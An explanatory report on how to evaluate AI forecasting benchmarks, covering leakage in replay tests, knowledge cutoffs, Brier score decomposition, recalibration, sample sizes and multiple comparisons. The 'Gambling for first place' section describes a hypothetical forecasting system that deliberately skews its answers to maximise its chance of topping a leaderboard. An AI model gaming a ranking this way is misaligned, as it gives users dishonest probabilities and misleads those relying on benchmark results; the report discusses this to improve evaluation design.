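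Search still helps after evaluators have closed most of the leaks. It improved the Brier scores of eight of the nine models on Hindcast and all 12 on Forecast-Dojo. Qwen3-32B had the largest proportional gain on Hindcast, improving from 0.234 to 0.179. The gains on Hindcast came mainly from sports, awards and trading questions, while search made forecasts worse on entertainment questions. Most of the entertainment questions asked whether a song would reach number one on a Billboard chart, and nearly all resolved no. Models without search usually stayed near that base rate, but models with search moved away from it after reading comments from enthusiastic fans.

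Forecast-Dojo found that every model forecast less accurately than the market. The best, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 0.546 against the market's 0.498. These Brier scores add up the squared errors for all of a question's options, so they cannot be compared with ForecastBench's. Giving every option equal probability would have scored 0.771.

### Replay or live testing?

Replay is much faster than a live test. Murphy could run a program five times on 400 questions in one to three hours, for about $250. Replay can also be repeated, which lets researchers change one thing at a time. When Tao and colleagues gave Gemini 3.8 Flash evidence from different search services, its Brier score changed by up to 0.043, while switching between their four main models changed the score by only 0.027. A live test in which each system does its own searching can't separate the effect of the search service from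 that of the model.

Replay can't guarantee that the model didn't know the outcome, and the risk is largest for the newest models. Forecast-Dojo's test events begin on 1 March 2026, only 13 days after GPT-5.6 Sol's stated cutoff of 16 February. Paleka and colleagues suggest a margin of a few months. GPT-5.6 Sol also had the best score without any search, 0.650. That could reflect better judgment, fresher knowledge or some leakage, and the benchmark results can't show which.

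Replay questions also become unusable for newer models whose training data covers the outcomes. Hindcast's archive ends on 31 January 2026, so its current questions are useless for testing a model trained on data from that summer. Adding later questions would require a longer archive, or models would have to forecast from increasingly old posts. OracleProto avoids this by searching the live web, but its results can change from one run to the next. Its cutoff is always the day before resolution, so it only tests forecasting one day ahead. For at least one question, about a race in Monaco, a report of the result was already available on the cutoff day.

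ForecastGym's approach seems the best of the four for comparing models, because its evidence was recorded live and it ranks only models released before the questions opened. Its main drawback is that another language model chose the searches in advance, so it can't test how well a forecaster looks for information. It makes sense to use replay to develop systems and find out why they fail, and to base public rankings on live forecasts or evidence recorded live.

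### Same forecast date, different knowledge

A live benchmark prevents leakage, but it doesn't give every model equally recent knowledge. Suppose a benchmark asks five models on 1 October 2026 about an event on 31 October, without letting them search. The timeline uses the cutoffs that Forecast-Dojo lists, and treats a cutoff given only as a month as the end of that month. Equals signs mark the time covered by the training data, dots mark the gap between the cutoff and the forecast date, and an arrow marks the 30-day horizon. Each character stands for about half a month.

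```
                 Apr25 Jul25 Oct25 Jan26 Apr26 Jul26 Oct26   Days
Claude Opus 4.6  ====................................>>      518
GPT-5.4          ==========..........................>>      426
GPT-5.5          ================....................>>      334
Claude Opus 4.8  ====================................>>      273
GPT-5.6 Sol      =====================...............>>      257
```

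The last column gives the number of days from each model's cutoff to the resolution. The benchmark would record a horizon of 30 days for all five, but Claude Opus 4.6 is forecasting about 17 months ahead and GPT-5.6 Sol about eight and a half months ahead. The hurricane centre can update a late model's older run by shifting its forecast to the storm's current position, but there is no equivalent adjustment for a language model without search. The time since its cutoff also grows by two weeks with every ForecastBench round.

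*Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that models with more recent knowledge predict better when a question depends on recent trends, even without search. Forecast-Dojo's results fit this. Here are its Brier scores for the same five models on events from spring 2026:

| Model | Stated cutoff | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
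| GPT-5.6 Sol | February 2026 | 0.650 | 0.554 |
| GPT-5.5 | December 2025 | 0.698 | 0.564 |
| GPT-5.4 | August 2025 | 0.708 | 0.586 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | January 2026 | 0.725 | 0.589 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | May 2025 | 0.762 | 0.603 |

Within each company, the model with newer knowledge did better, and search narrowed the gap. With search, GPT-5.6 Sol's lead over GPT-5.4 fell from 0.058 to 0.032, and Claude Opus 4.8's lead over Opus 4.6 fell from 0.037 to 0.014. We would expect this if part of each lead came from newer knowledge. But newer models are usually better at reasoning too, and GPT-5.4 beat Claude Opus 4.8 despite having older knowledge, so we can't tell from these figures how much of each lead comes from newer knowledge.

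The easiest remedy is to show, beside each model's score, how old its knowledge was on the forecast date. Organisers could also compare models when their knowledge is the same age, for example by using only forecasts made six to nine months after each model's cutoff. Those forecasts would be about different questions, so the scores would need to be adjusted for difficulty. Both methods depend on the cutoff being right, and for gpt-oss-120b the stated and measured cutoffs were about ten months apart.

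Prophet Arena and ForecastGym deal with the problem more directly by giving every model the same recent evidence. None of ForecastGym's models beat a constant forecast of 50% without evidence, and all of them improved with it. The evidence has to be dated, because Claude Sonnet 5 took undated pages about a team's 2018 win to be about the coming match. The choice of source also matters, since the ranking of the four main models with Tavily's evidence did not correlate with their ranking with Exa's. Four models are too few to prove much, but organisers should at least name the source and preferably combine several.

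Organisers can also stop asking old models for new forecasts. ForecastBench already leaves models out of its difficulty estimates once they are more than a year past their knowledge cutoff. On 1 October 2026, that rule would exclude two of the five models above, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Applying it to the rankings as well would stop an old model's score from sinking as its knowledge ages, but would leave fewer models to link new entries to old ones. The leaderboard can keep the scores an old model earned while its knowledge was fresh and show the dates of those forecasts.

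## Should a benchmark reward calibration or discrimination?

A forecaster can lose points by failing to tell likely events from unlikely ones. It can also tell them apart well but assign the wrong probabilities, for example by saying 95% for events that happen 75% of the time. The Brier score combines both errors in one number. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to separate them.

### Taking a Brier score apart

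Sort the forecasts into groups, so that every forecast in a group is the same number. Suppose each forecast in group k says f, and a share o of the group's events happened. The group's average squared error is:

o(1 − f)² + (1 − o)f² = (f − o)² + o(1 − o)

This is the formula for the expected Brier score from the first section, with the observed share in place of the true probability. Now average over all the groups, counting each by its size, and write ō for the base rate of the whole set. The shares o average out to ō, so the average of o² is ō² plus the variance of the shares. The leftover term therefore becomes:

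average of o(1 − o) = ō(1 − ō) − average of (o − ō)²

Putting the pieces together gives Murphy's result:

Brier score = average of (f − o)² − average of (o − ō)² + ō(1 − ō)

= miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

Meteorologists call the first two terms reliability and resolution. Miscalibration is zero when every group's forecast f equals its share o. Discrimination is large when o differs widely between groups. Uncertainty depends only on the questions.

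Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* explains the terms more simply by replacing each forecast with the share of events in its group that happened. In hindsight, no other choice of one forecast per group would score better. Miscalibration is how much this replacement improves the Brier score. Discrimination is how much better the new forecasts score than always forecasting the base rate.

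### A hundred cardinals

Paleka and colleagues use a papal conclave to show that a better-calibrated forecaster can make worse forecasts. One of 100 cardinals will become pope, and there is a question about each. The first forecaster gives every cardinal 1%. The second gives five front-runners 10% each and the other 95 cardinals 0.5% each, and one of the front-runners wins.

| | Everyone at 1% | Front-runners at 10%, others at 0.5% |
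|---|---|---|
| Miscalibration | 0 | 0.00052 |
| Discrimination | 0 | 0.0019 |
| Uncertainty | 0.0099 | 0.0099 |
| Brier score | 0.0099 | 0.0085 |

The forecaster who picked front-runners has the better Brier score but is worse calibrated, because 20% of the cardinals given a 10% chance became pope. The other forecaster needed to know only the number of cardinals to be perfectly calibrated.

The forecaster who favored the front-runners was also lucky. If an outsider had won, that forecaster would have scored 0.0104, worse than giving everyone 1%. Favoring the front-runners gives a better score on average as long as the five together have more than about a 28% chance of winning. Small groups also make even honest, accurate forecasters look miscalibrated. This forecaster's measured miscalibration would be about 0.0005 whoever won, because one winner among five people can produce a rate of 0%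 or 20% but never the forecast 10%.

### Sharpness, or a single score

In the influential paper *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) argue that a forecaster should be as sharp as possible, subject to being calibrated. They wrote about quantities such as temperature, where a sharp forecast is a narrow range. For yes-or-no questions, a sharp forecast is close to 0% or 100%. Sharpness depends only on the forecasts, so a forecaster can be sharp simply by being overconfident, and the calibration condition prevents this.

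Among perfectly calibrated forecasters, this principle agrees with the Brier score. If every f equals its o, the discrimination term is the spread of the forecasts around the base rate, so the sharpest forecaster has the best score. But real forecasters are never perfectly calibrated on a finite set of questions, and the principle doesn't rank imperfectly calibrated ones. Read strictly, the principle would put the forecaster who gave every cardinal 1% first. An organiser could tolerate some miscalibration as bad luck, but the ranking would then depend on how much. Gneiting and Katzfuss (2014) add in *Probabilistic Forecasting* that the aim is sharpness given the information available, so a model without a search tool should usually be less sharp than one with it.

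A proper score settles the trade-off between calibration and discrimination without requiring a tolerance. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (Bröcker, 2008) shows that every strictly proper score splits into terms like Murphy's, and that improving either calibration or discrimination while the other stays the same improves the score. Neither term is enough to rank forecasters by itself. A forecaster who always gives the base rate is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination. A forecaster who gives 10% to events that always happen and 90% to events that never do gets the highest possible discrimination term, because the forecasts separate the two groups perfectly, even though they point in the wrong direction.

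Diagrams don't replace the score either. *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023) compared official weather forecasts with those from an automated system and found that plots of calibration and of hits and false alarms left it unclear which was better overall.

Calibration and discrimination are still worth reporting separately, because a single score doesn't tell people whether a forecaster suits their purpose. If protecting a site from a flood costs $1 million and an unprotected flood costs $10 million, protection is worth buying whenever the chance of a flood is above 10%. If a forecaster gives a 5% chance to floods that happen 20% of the time, the site's owner does nothing and loses $2 million on average instead of $1 million. This owner needs calibrated probabilities, but a charity that can afford to protect only five of 50 sites just needs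 the sites ranked correctly by risk, so the same forecaster could serve it well.

A company with hundreds of past forecasts from a model can correct the model's probabilities itself, so it should care mostly about discrimination. Someone who asks a chatbot one question can't do this and has to take the probability as given, so they need it to be calibrated. Developers need to measure both because poor calibration and poor discrimination require different fixes. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026), a benchmark of questions about a simulated world, reports calibration diagnostics alongside its Brier scores for this reason. Paleka and colleagues recommend reporting at least the Brier score, calibration and the logarithmic score.

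A benchmark should rank forecasters by one proper score and report miscalibration and discrimination next to it. Those two terms are hard to measure because Murphy designed his method for repeated forecasts of one kind of event, such as rain.

### The same forecasts, worded the other way round

Merkle and Hartman point out that "yes" has no fixed meaning across a mixed set of questions. "Will the minister resign?" and "Will the minister stay?" are the same question, and a forecaster who says 30% to one should say 70% to the other. The Brier score is the same for either wording, but the calibration and discrimination terms can change.

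Suppose a forecaster answers 20 questions. It gives ten of the events a 70% chance, and nine of them happen. It gives the other ten a 30% chance, and five happen. Both sets of forecasts are 20 points too low, so miscalibration is 0.04, discrimination is 0.04 and the Brier score is 0.21. If we reword the ten 30% questions so that yes becomes no, the forecaster gives all 20 events a 70% chance, and 14 of them happen, which is exactly 70%. Miscalibration and discrimination both fall to zero, but the Brier score is still 0.21.

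Merkle and Hartman suggest wording each question so that yes means a change in the status quo, where that makes sense. For the rest, they randomly shuffle the answer labels many times, calculate the terms each time and average the results. For yes-or-no questions, the shuffling makes the base rate close to 50%.

Shuffling has a serious drawback for language models because it can hide their tendency to say yes too often. If a model's forecasts are ten points too high on questions as written, they are ten points too low on the reworded versions, and the two errors largely cancel when they fall in the same group. Status quo wording keeps this fault visible. Most benchmark questions already ask whether something will happen, so organisers could mostly achieve this wording by changing the exceptions.

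### Hiding one horizon behind another

Averaging over horizons can also hide miscalibration. Suppose a model makes 200 forecasts at 7 days and 200 at 365 days, and at each horizon half the forecasts are 70% and half are 30%.

| | 7 days | 365 days | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events that happened after a 70% forecast | 80% | 60% | 70% |
| Events that happened after a 30% forecast | 20% | 40% | 30% |
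| Miscalibration | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Discrimination | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Brier score | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.21 |

The model is underconfident on questions that resolve in a week and overconfident on questions that resolve in a year, and its year-ahead forecasts are no better than answering 50% to every question. The opposite errors cancel when we pool the two sets of forecasts, so the model looks perfectly calibrated.

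On a live benchmark the short forecasts resolve first. A developer who checks the model after ten days would see underconfidence and might adjust it to say 80% and 20% instead. That would improve the 7-day score to 0.16, but a year later the 365-day score would have worsened from 0.25 to 0.28. A benchmark should therefore report miscalibration for each horizon. Underconfidence and overconfidence can also cancel between market questions and dataset questions, or between topics. Pooling can hide miscalibration in these cases, just as pooling places with different base rates can create false skill.

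### Small groups and a method without bins

Murphy's formula assumes that forecasters use a few distinct numbers. Language models may answer 63% on one question and 64% on the next, so analysts sort the forecasts into bins, such as 60–70%. If the bins were so narrow that each held one forecast, the share of questions that resolved yes in each bin would be 0 or 1. Miscalibration would then equal the Brier score, and every forecaster would get the maximum discrimination score.

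Wider bins reduce this problem but don't remove it. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who answers 100 questions, ten each at 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%, will on average have a measured miscalibration of 0.017 by chance alone. With 1,500 questions, the average is 0.001. Ferro and Fricker (2012) showed that the standard method overestimates miscalibration and underestimates uncertainty, while its error in discrimination can go either way. They also proved that no unbiased version of the decomposition exists, though they proposed a better one.

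Binning also causes a smaller problem. Siegert explains that when different forecasts share a bin, the three terms usually don't add up to the Brier score, because they describe the bin averages and not the forecasts themselves. Defining miscalibration as the improvement in score from recalibrating the original forecasts solves this.

In *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020) replaced hand-chosen bins with a procedure called CORP. It sorts the forecasts from lowest to highest and assumes only that events should not become less frequent as the forecasts rise. Wherever the observed share of events falls instead, it merges the neighbouring groups.

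For example, suppose a forecaster says 10%, 20%, 30%, 60% and 80%, and the outcomes are 0, 1, 0, 1 and 1, where 1 means yes. The drop from 1 to 0 breaks the rule, so CORP replaces the second and third forecasts with the average of their outcomes, 0.5. The recalibrated forecasts are 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1. The original Brier score is 0.188 and the recalibrated one is 0.100, so miscalibration is 0.088. Always forecasting the base rate of 60% scores 0.240, so discrimination is 0.140.

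CORP has no settings for the analyst to choose, as *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023), a later paper with nearly the same title, points out. Two people with the same data will therefore get the same answer, which matters on a public leaderboard. But five questions can't show that events this forecaster gives a 60% chance are certain to happen. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* warns that the measured terms overstate what recalibration could achieve, so an assessment based on them alone is misleading. Accounting for luck still requires more questions and honest error bars.

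### Weighted terms and four tournament systems

Benchmarks rarely count all forecasts equally. Merkle and Hartman extended Murphy's decomposition to weighted averages such as the one in the ACE tournament, which averages each question's daily scores and then averages across questions. Each forecast has a weight, and the weights sum to 1. A group's size becomes the sum of its weights, its share o becomes a weighted share, and the three terms otherwise stay the same. ForecastBench could use this version by giving market questions half the total weight.

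They applied it to four ACE systems that each made 8,968 daily forecasts on 76 questions, some with up to five possible answers. The scores use Brier's original formula, so they are about twice the usual size. The last column subtracts miscalibration from the score, giving the score each system would have had with perfect recalibration in hindsight.

| System | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Brier score | Score if recalibrated |
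|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.198 | 0.607 | 0.359 | 0.161 |
| 2 | 0.149 | 0.597 | 0.321 | 0.172 |
| 3 | 0.138 | 0.573 | 0.334 | 0.196 |
| 4 | 0.136 | 0.553 | 0.351 | 0.215 |

System 2 won, although it was not the best at either discrimination or calibration. System 1 was the best at discrimination but came last, and System 4 was the best calibrated but came third. If all four had been perfectly recalibrated, System 1 would have come first.

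That reversal is less certain than it looks. Changing the bin width from ten points to five shifted System 2's terms by about 0.02 each, twice the discrimination gap between Systems 1 and 2. Questions with several answers also create many small groups, which probably inflates both terms for every system. Across the random relabellings, System 2's lead over System 3 in discrimination was only just distinguishable from zero, and their difference in calibration was not distinguishable from zero.

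The method also requires every forecaster to have answered the same questions. On a live leaderboard, two entries can have different discrimination terms just because one question set contained more easy questions. ForecastBench's difficulty adjustment for Brier scores doesn't carry over to the separate terms, so organisers should compare those terms only on shared questions.

### How well calibrated are language models?

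Bosse and colleagues published both terms for five models on their 1,499 questions from autumn 2025. The models forecast from web research done in late October, and the questions were due to resolve by the end of the year, so the longest horizon was about ten weeks. The last column again assumes perfect recalibration.

| Model | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Brier score | Score if recalibrated |
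|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.013 | 0.085 | 0.134 | 0.121 |
| GPT-5 | 0.018 | 0.076 | 0.149 | 0.131 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.015 | 0.067 | 0.155 | 0.140 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.022 | 0.063 | 0.165 | 0.143 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.026 | 0.054 | 0.179 | 0.153 |

About 70% of the gap between the best and worst models comes from discrimination. GPT-5 Mini was slightly better calibrated than GPT-5 but clearly worse at telling events apart, and it ranked lower. Perfect recalibration would leave the order unchanged. It would, however, put GPT-5 slightly ahead of an uncorrected Gemini 3 Pro, so recalibrating only one of two competing models can swap them. (Gemini 3 Pro came out later and worked from GPT-5's saved research.)

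On average, all the models overestimated the chance of yes. Their mean forecasts were between 37% and 42%, but only 29% of the events happened. This bias of 8 to 13 points alone contributes 0.006 to 0.016 to miscalibration, a large part of the totals. Bosse and colleagues also noticed that questions about whether a large institution would carry out an announced plan within three months almost always resolved no.

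They then tested a more expensive method on 500 of the questions, in which the program first researched and forecast three to five smaller questions. The Brier score improved from 0.141 to 0.132. Miscalibration fell from 0.026 to 0.008, but discrimination also fell, from 0.091 to 0.083. The extra research made the probabilities better calibrated but no better at separating events that happened from those that didn't, and a simple correction to the probabilities might have done as much. Even the calibration gain is uncertain, because the same model's miscalibration was only 0.013 on the full set, half its value on the 500 questions, which were about a third of the set. Miscalibration estimates that vary this much are too noisy to explain a Brier score improvement of 0.009.

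Splitting the Brier score can also show when a better score doesn't mean better forecasting. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* divides Polymarket questions into those that resolved before and after the models' training cutoffs. Anthropic's Claude Opus had a better Brier score on the later questions, 0.193 against 0.207. Its miscalibration fell from 0.023 to 0.012, but its discrimination also fell, from 0.048 to 0.034, as we would expect if it could no longer remember some outcomes. Uncertainty fell by 0.018 because the later questions had a more lopsided base rate. The model's lead over always forecasting the base rate shrank from 0.026 to 0.022. The ranges around its calibration and discrimination figures overlap, so both changes could be partly luck.

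Newer models still have calibration problems when they judge evidence on unfamiliar subjects. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) asked models how likely scientific claims were, given evidence, which is a different task from forecasting. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Opus 5 scored worse than a constant answer of 50%, mainly because of poor calibration, although their discrimination was better than chance. Telling them that half the claims were true helped only a little. Training a model on proper scores improved both calibration and discrimination, but only the improvement in calibration carried over to other scientific fields. If forecasting works the same way, good calibration on every subject in a mixed benchmark could hide the fact that a model knows almost nothing about some of them.

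There is much less evidence on how calibration changes with horizon. Ye and colleagues set the forecast date at 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of each market's life and found that the Brier scores of two small models barely changed, with Qwen3-8B staying near 0.21. They didn't split these scores into calibration and discrimination, so one could have improved while the other worsened. Most of their markets closed within weeks of the forecast, and they caution that the test provides little evidence about long horizons.

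### Recalibrating before the next round

Platt scaling is the usual way to correct a model's probabilities. It converts each probability to log odds, multiplies the log odds by one fitted number, adds another, and converts the result back to a probability. With a multiplier of 1.5 and nothing added, 70% becomes 78% and 30% becomes 22%. The order of the forecasts stays the same, so the correction can't improve discrimination.

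Kevin Murphy tried this on the forecasting program he tested on ForecastBench questions. He found no statistically clear gain when the program used Gemini 3.1 Pro. When it used Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, preliminary tests showed gains of 0.7 points on the Brier Index with market prices and 1.5 without them. A version that also fitted a separate adjustment for each question source gained 1.0 points with prices and 1.8 without. Separate adjustments can change the order of forecasts from different sources, so they can improve discrimination as well as calibration. The gains were probably smaller with prices because market prices are usually well calibrated already.

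A gain of one or two points is enough to move a model above others with similar scores. Ranking models by their recalibrated scores would instead reward discrimination, which is harder to improve afterwards than calibration.

Fitting corrections to the test questions would create artificial skill, as in the climate hindcasts. An organiser who wants a table of corrected forecasts should fit each model's correction on earlier rounds that have fully closed, separately for each horizon, and apply it to later rounds. New entries have no earlier rounds, so they would appear uncorrected at first. On the main leaderboard it is simpler to score forecasts as submitted, since any team can recalibrate its own before the deadline.

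## How many resolved questions does a ranking need?

Luck, like recalibration, can move a model several places up a leaderboard. In the first section's coin-toss example, a forecaster who says 60% scores only 0.01 worse in the long run than one who correctly says 50%. The number of questions needed to detect a gap this small depends on how much the difference between the two scores varies from question to question.

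Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for it. If the true gap is δ and the per-question differences have a standard deviation of σ, then:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate, the chance of finding a gap when the forecasters are equally good, at 5%. The 0.84 sets the *power*, the chance of detecting a real gap, at 80%. For the coin tosses σ is 0.10, so the test needs about 785 tosses.

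A σ of 0.15 is a plausible assumption for a forecasting benchmark, because two forecasters who differ by 15 percentage points on questions with close to even odds produce about that much variation. Detecting a gap of 0.02, the size of GPT-4.5's deficit to the superforecasters in 2025, would then take about 440 independent questions.

| True gap in Brier score | Independent questions needed | Forecasts needed if each data series supplies eight |
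|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 71 | 320 |
| 0.02 | 440 | 2,000 |
| 0.01 | 1,800 | 7,900 |
| 0.005 | 7,100 | 32,000 |

Halving the gap quadruples the number of questions. (The last column allows for correlated forecasts, explained below.)

Ranking forecasters who mostly agree takes fewer questions. Dominus's interval for the superforecasters against the market price, calculated on 57 questions, implies a σ of about 0.065, so detecting a gap of 0.02 would take only about 83 questions. But the gaps between such forecasters are usually smaller too. FutureSearch's *Evaluating AI Forecasting At Scale* says that telling a good forecaster from a great one takes 1,000 or more hard questions. With a σ of 0.15, 1,000 questions would be enough to detect a gap of 0.013.

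Small contests often pick the wrong winner. In Metaculus' *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World*, Nikos Bosse simulated a forecaster who knew every true probability and rivals whose forecasts contained random errors. A rival who was off by 6.5 percentage points on average still won 24% of the 50-question contests. Even with 100 questions, a statistical test detected a fairly large difference in skill less than half the time. Real contests are harder to judge because their questions are often related, while the simulated questions were independent.

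### Why the same questions help

*Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) tested 12 models on 334 Metaculus questions. OpenAI's o3 came first with a score of 0.135 and o3-pro second with 0.139, each with a standard error of about 0.01, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.18 across questions. If the two models had answered separate sets of questions, detecting a gap of 0.02 between them would take roughly 1,250 questions per model, because the variation in both sets would count.

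When both answer the same questions, much of the variation cancels, as it did for the hurricane models:

variance of the difference = σ_A² + σ_B² − 2r σ_A σ_B

Here r is the correlation between the two models' scores. When r is 0.65, the standard deviation of the difference falls to 0.15 and the number of questions needed falls to 440. But confirming a gap as small as o3's lead over o3-pro would take about 15,000 questions.

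The saving is similar on ordinary AI tests. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) compared 40 pairs of models on a public leaderboard and found that a paired test typically needed less than half as many questions as the unpaired formula requires. FutureSearch also uses paired comparisons for its systems, because the interval around one system's Brier score mostly reflects how hard the questions were.

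### Many questions, one event

All these figures assume that the questions are independent. But a ForecastBench entry that misreads a data series can lose points at up to eight horizons. If the score differences within a series have a correlation of 0.5, the number of forecasts needed grows by a factor called the *design effect*:

1 + (8 − 1) × 0.5 = 4.5

The 440 questions become about 2,000 forecasts from about 250 series. Adding more horizons hardly helps because, at this correlation, a series provides no more information than two independent questions, however many forecasts it includes.

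Market questions are also related. Metaculus often splits one economic statistic into several questions, such as whether inflation will be below 2%, between 2% and 3%, or above 3%, and a single data release settles them all. The 1,499 questions from Bosse and colleagues include separate ones on whether the 2025 Atlantic hurricane season would have at least 15 named storms, at least four major hurricanes, or total storm energy above a threshold, all of which are more likely in a busy season.

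When the same event settles several questions, treating those questions as independent makes a lead look more certain than it is. Suppose a benchmark covers ten events, each of which settles ten questions. Model X scores 0.10 better than model Y on every question about six events, and 0.10 worse on every question about the other four, so its average lead is 0.02. A bootstrap that resamples individual questions gives a 95% interval of 0.001 to 0.039, so X seems to be better. A bootstrap that resamples whole events gives −0.04 to 0.08. The second interval is the sensible one, since a model exactly as good as Y would beat it on at least six of ten events about 38% of the time.

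Clustered standard errors do the same job with a formula. Miller applied them to DROP, a reading test that asks several questions about each passage, which raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points. Kotawala examined the top ten models on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. Four of the nine gaps between neighbouring models were too small for the test to detect reliably, and accounting for correlation within subjects raised the number to six. Few forecasting benchmarks have close to 12,032 resolved questions.

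The right unit to resample depends on what the questions share:

| Unit | What it allows for | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Several questions settled by one election, war or data release | Links that nobody noticed when grouping the questions |
| Data series | The same series at several horizons and in several rounds | A shock that moves many series at once, such as a stock market crash |
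| Forecasting round | Everything that happened to the questions asked on one date | Events that affect questions from several rounds |

The safest approach is to try all three and report the widest interval. But larger units mean fewer groups, and *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) warns that intervals based on only a few groups tend to be too narrow. Small-sample corrections help, but they still rely on the groups in the sample. With only one group, as with the superforecasters' single round, we can't estimate from the sample how much results vary between groups.

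Bosse and colleagues resampled questions individually and found that GPT-5 beat GPT-5 Mini in 99.1% of 10,000 resamples. They had tried to write questions with independent outcomes, and most pairs they checked within a topic concerned quite different things. But 121 of the questions were about diplomacy over the war in Gaza, so their outcomes may be related and the true figure is probably somewhat lower. They also tested researching smaller questions first. This more expensive method won in 94.4% of resamples. They call the improvement significant, though it falls just short of the usual 95% even for a one-sided test.

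### Errors that last for days

Weather forecast errors on consecutive days are correlated, as are errors in hurricane forecasts made six hours apart, so 90 daily scores contain less information than 90 independent ones.

In 1995 the economists Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano proposed a test that allows for this, and meteorologists use it too. It takes the daily differences between two forecasters' scores and adjusts the variance of their average:

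variance of the average = (σ² / n) × (1 + 2r₁ + 2r₂ + 2r₃ + …)

Here r₁ is the correlation between differences one day apart, r₂ between differences two days apart, and so on. If r₁ is 0.5 and each later correlation is half the one before, the bracket adds up to 3, and 90 days count as 30 independent days. For forecasts made h days ahead, the usual version stops the sum at h − 1 days, because forecasts further apart cover separate periods.

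*Block resampling* needs no formula for the correlations. It draws runs of consecutive days, perhaps ten days each, so that each run keeps its pattern of good and bad spells. The runs must be longer than a typical spell but short enough that the data contain many of them.

ForecastBench holds a round every two weeks, so a 30-day forecast overlaps with those from the next two rounds, and blocks of three or more rounds make sense for resampling. A 365-day forecast overlaps with those from the next 26 rounds. Two years of rounds therefore contain only about two separate year-ahead periods, and resampling cannot make that a large sample.

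### Gambling for first place

Correlated questions also reward gambling. Paleka and colleagues describe a system asked in September 2024 about political and economic events in 2025, such as whether the US government would resume collecting student loan payments. Many answers depended on who won the presidential election in November. An honest system would estimate each probability under both winners and average the two. A system would have a better chance of finishing first if it assumed that one candidate would win. It would probably do very badly half the time, but it would beat every honest forecaster the other half.

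Suppose a hidden fair coin decides whether every question in a set has a 2/3 or a 1/3 chance of resolving yes. A forecaster who always says 50% has an expected Brier score of 0.25 either way. One who always says 2/3 has an expected score of 0.222 if that is right and 0.333 if it is wrong, an average of 0.278. With enough questions, the second forecaster is worse on average but beats the first about half the time. If a third forecaster always says 1/3, the first almost never ranks top. Adding questions that depend on the same coin, such as more questions about one election, makes this more certain.

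Some forecasters do aim for first place. Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest as saying, "I tried to deliberately structure my answers to maximize my probability of winning". The winner also preferred answers that few competitors had given, since being right along with everyone else would not improve their rank.

Paleka and colleagues doubt that language models gamble like this deliberately, partly because their forecasts on related questions are often inconsistent. But a leaderboard with many entries can reward such bets even when nobody intends them. If some models lean towards one party winning and some towards the other, the election result will put one group at the top. A team that can submit two entries could also back a different candidate with each.

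### The best of a hundred

The top entry is probably overrated even without gambling. Suppose 100 entries are all as accurate as the market price, each answers 440 independent questions, and one entry's luck is independent of another's. With the assumed standard deviation of 0.15, the standard error of each entry's gap to the market is 0.007, and the best of the 100 will appear to beat the market by 0.018 on average. Its expected lead over the market on the next 440 questions is zero. Real entries share some of their luck because they answer the same questions, which makes the effect smaller. They also differ in skill, so the leader is probably good, but not as good as its score suggests.

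Metaculus limited this problem in its contest between bots and professional forecasters by choosing the best bots on one set of questions and testing them on another. According to *Metaculus Q4 AI Benchmarking Bots Are Closing the Gap*, 280 questions went only to the bots and 122 went to both groups. Metaculus ranked the bots on the first set by the lower end of their 95% intervals, which lowers the rank of a bot whose high score is based on little evidence, and gave less weight to groups of related questions. The split leaves fewer questions for each step. The questions for professionals were also a little harder, so the best bots on the first set may not have been the best on the second.

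Someone who tests many entries can also use a stricter threshold for each test. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the 5% false-alarm rate by the number of tests, so with 100 tests each result needs a p-value below 0.0005. A p-value is the chance of a result at least this extreme if there is no real difference. The correction keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%, but detecting a gap of 0.02 then takes about 1,050 independent questions instead of 440. *Holm's method* gives the same guarantee and is slightly less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 5% divided by 100, the next with 5% divided by 99, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold.

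The *Benjamini–Hochberg method*, which Dominus used for ForecastBench's 527 entries, limits the expected share of false alarms among claimed discoveries to 5%. With five tests, it compares the smallest p-value with 0.01, the second with 0.02, and so on up to 0.05. It accepts every result up to the last one at or below its threshold. If the p-values are 0.004, 0.017, 0.028, 0.20 and 0.60, it accepts three, while Bonferroni and Holm accept only the first. Benjamini–Hochberg suits a search for promising entries, but a claim that one particular entry is the best needs the stricter standard of Bonferroni or Holm.

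The number of bootstrap resamples can limit which corrections for multiple comparisons are possible. Dominus drew 2,000 resamples, so its smallest possible p-value was 0.0005, but a Bonferroni correction for 527 tests requires a p-value below 0.000095. Testing at that threshold would take well over 10,000 resamples.

### A new leaderboard every night

ForecastBench updates nightly, so people can check for a significant lead every day. Suppose two entries are equally good and someone tests the gap at the 5% level after each of ten equal batches of questions. The chance that at least one test shows a significant difference is about 19%. With 100 batches, it is about 37%. A company that checks every night and announces the first good result will often announce a lead that is due to chance. The 50-day wait for the tournament leaderboard delays the first check but doesn't limit later ones.

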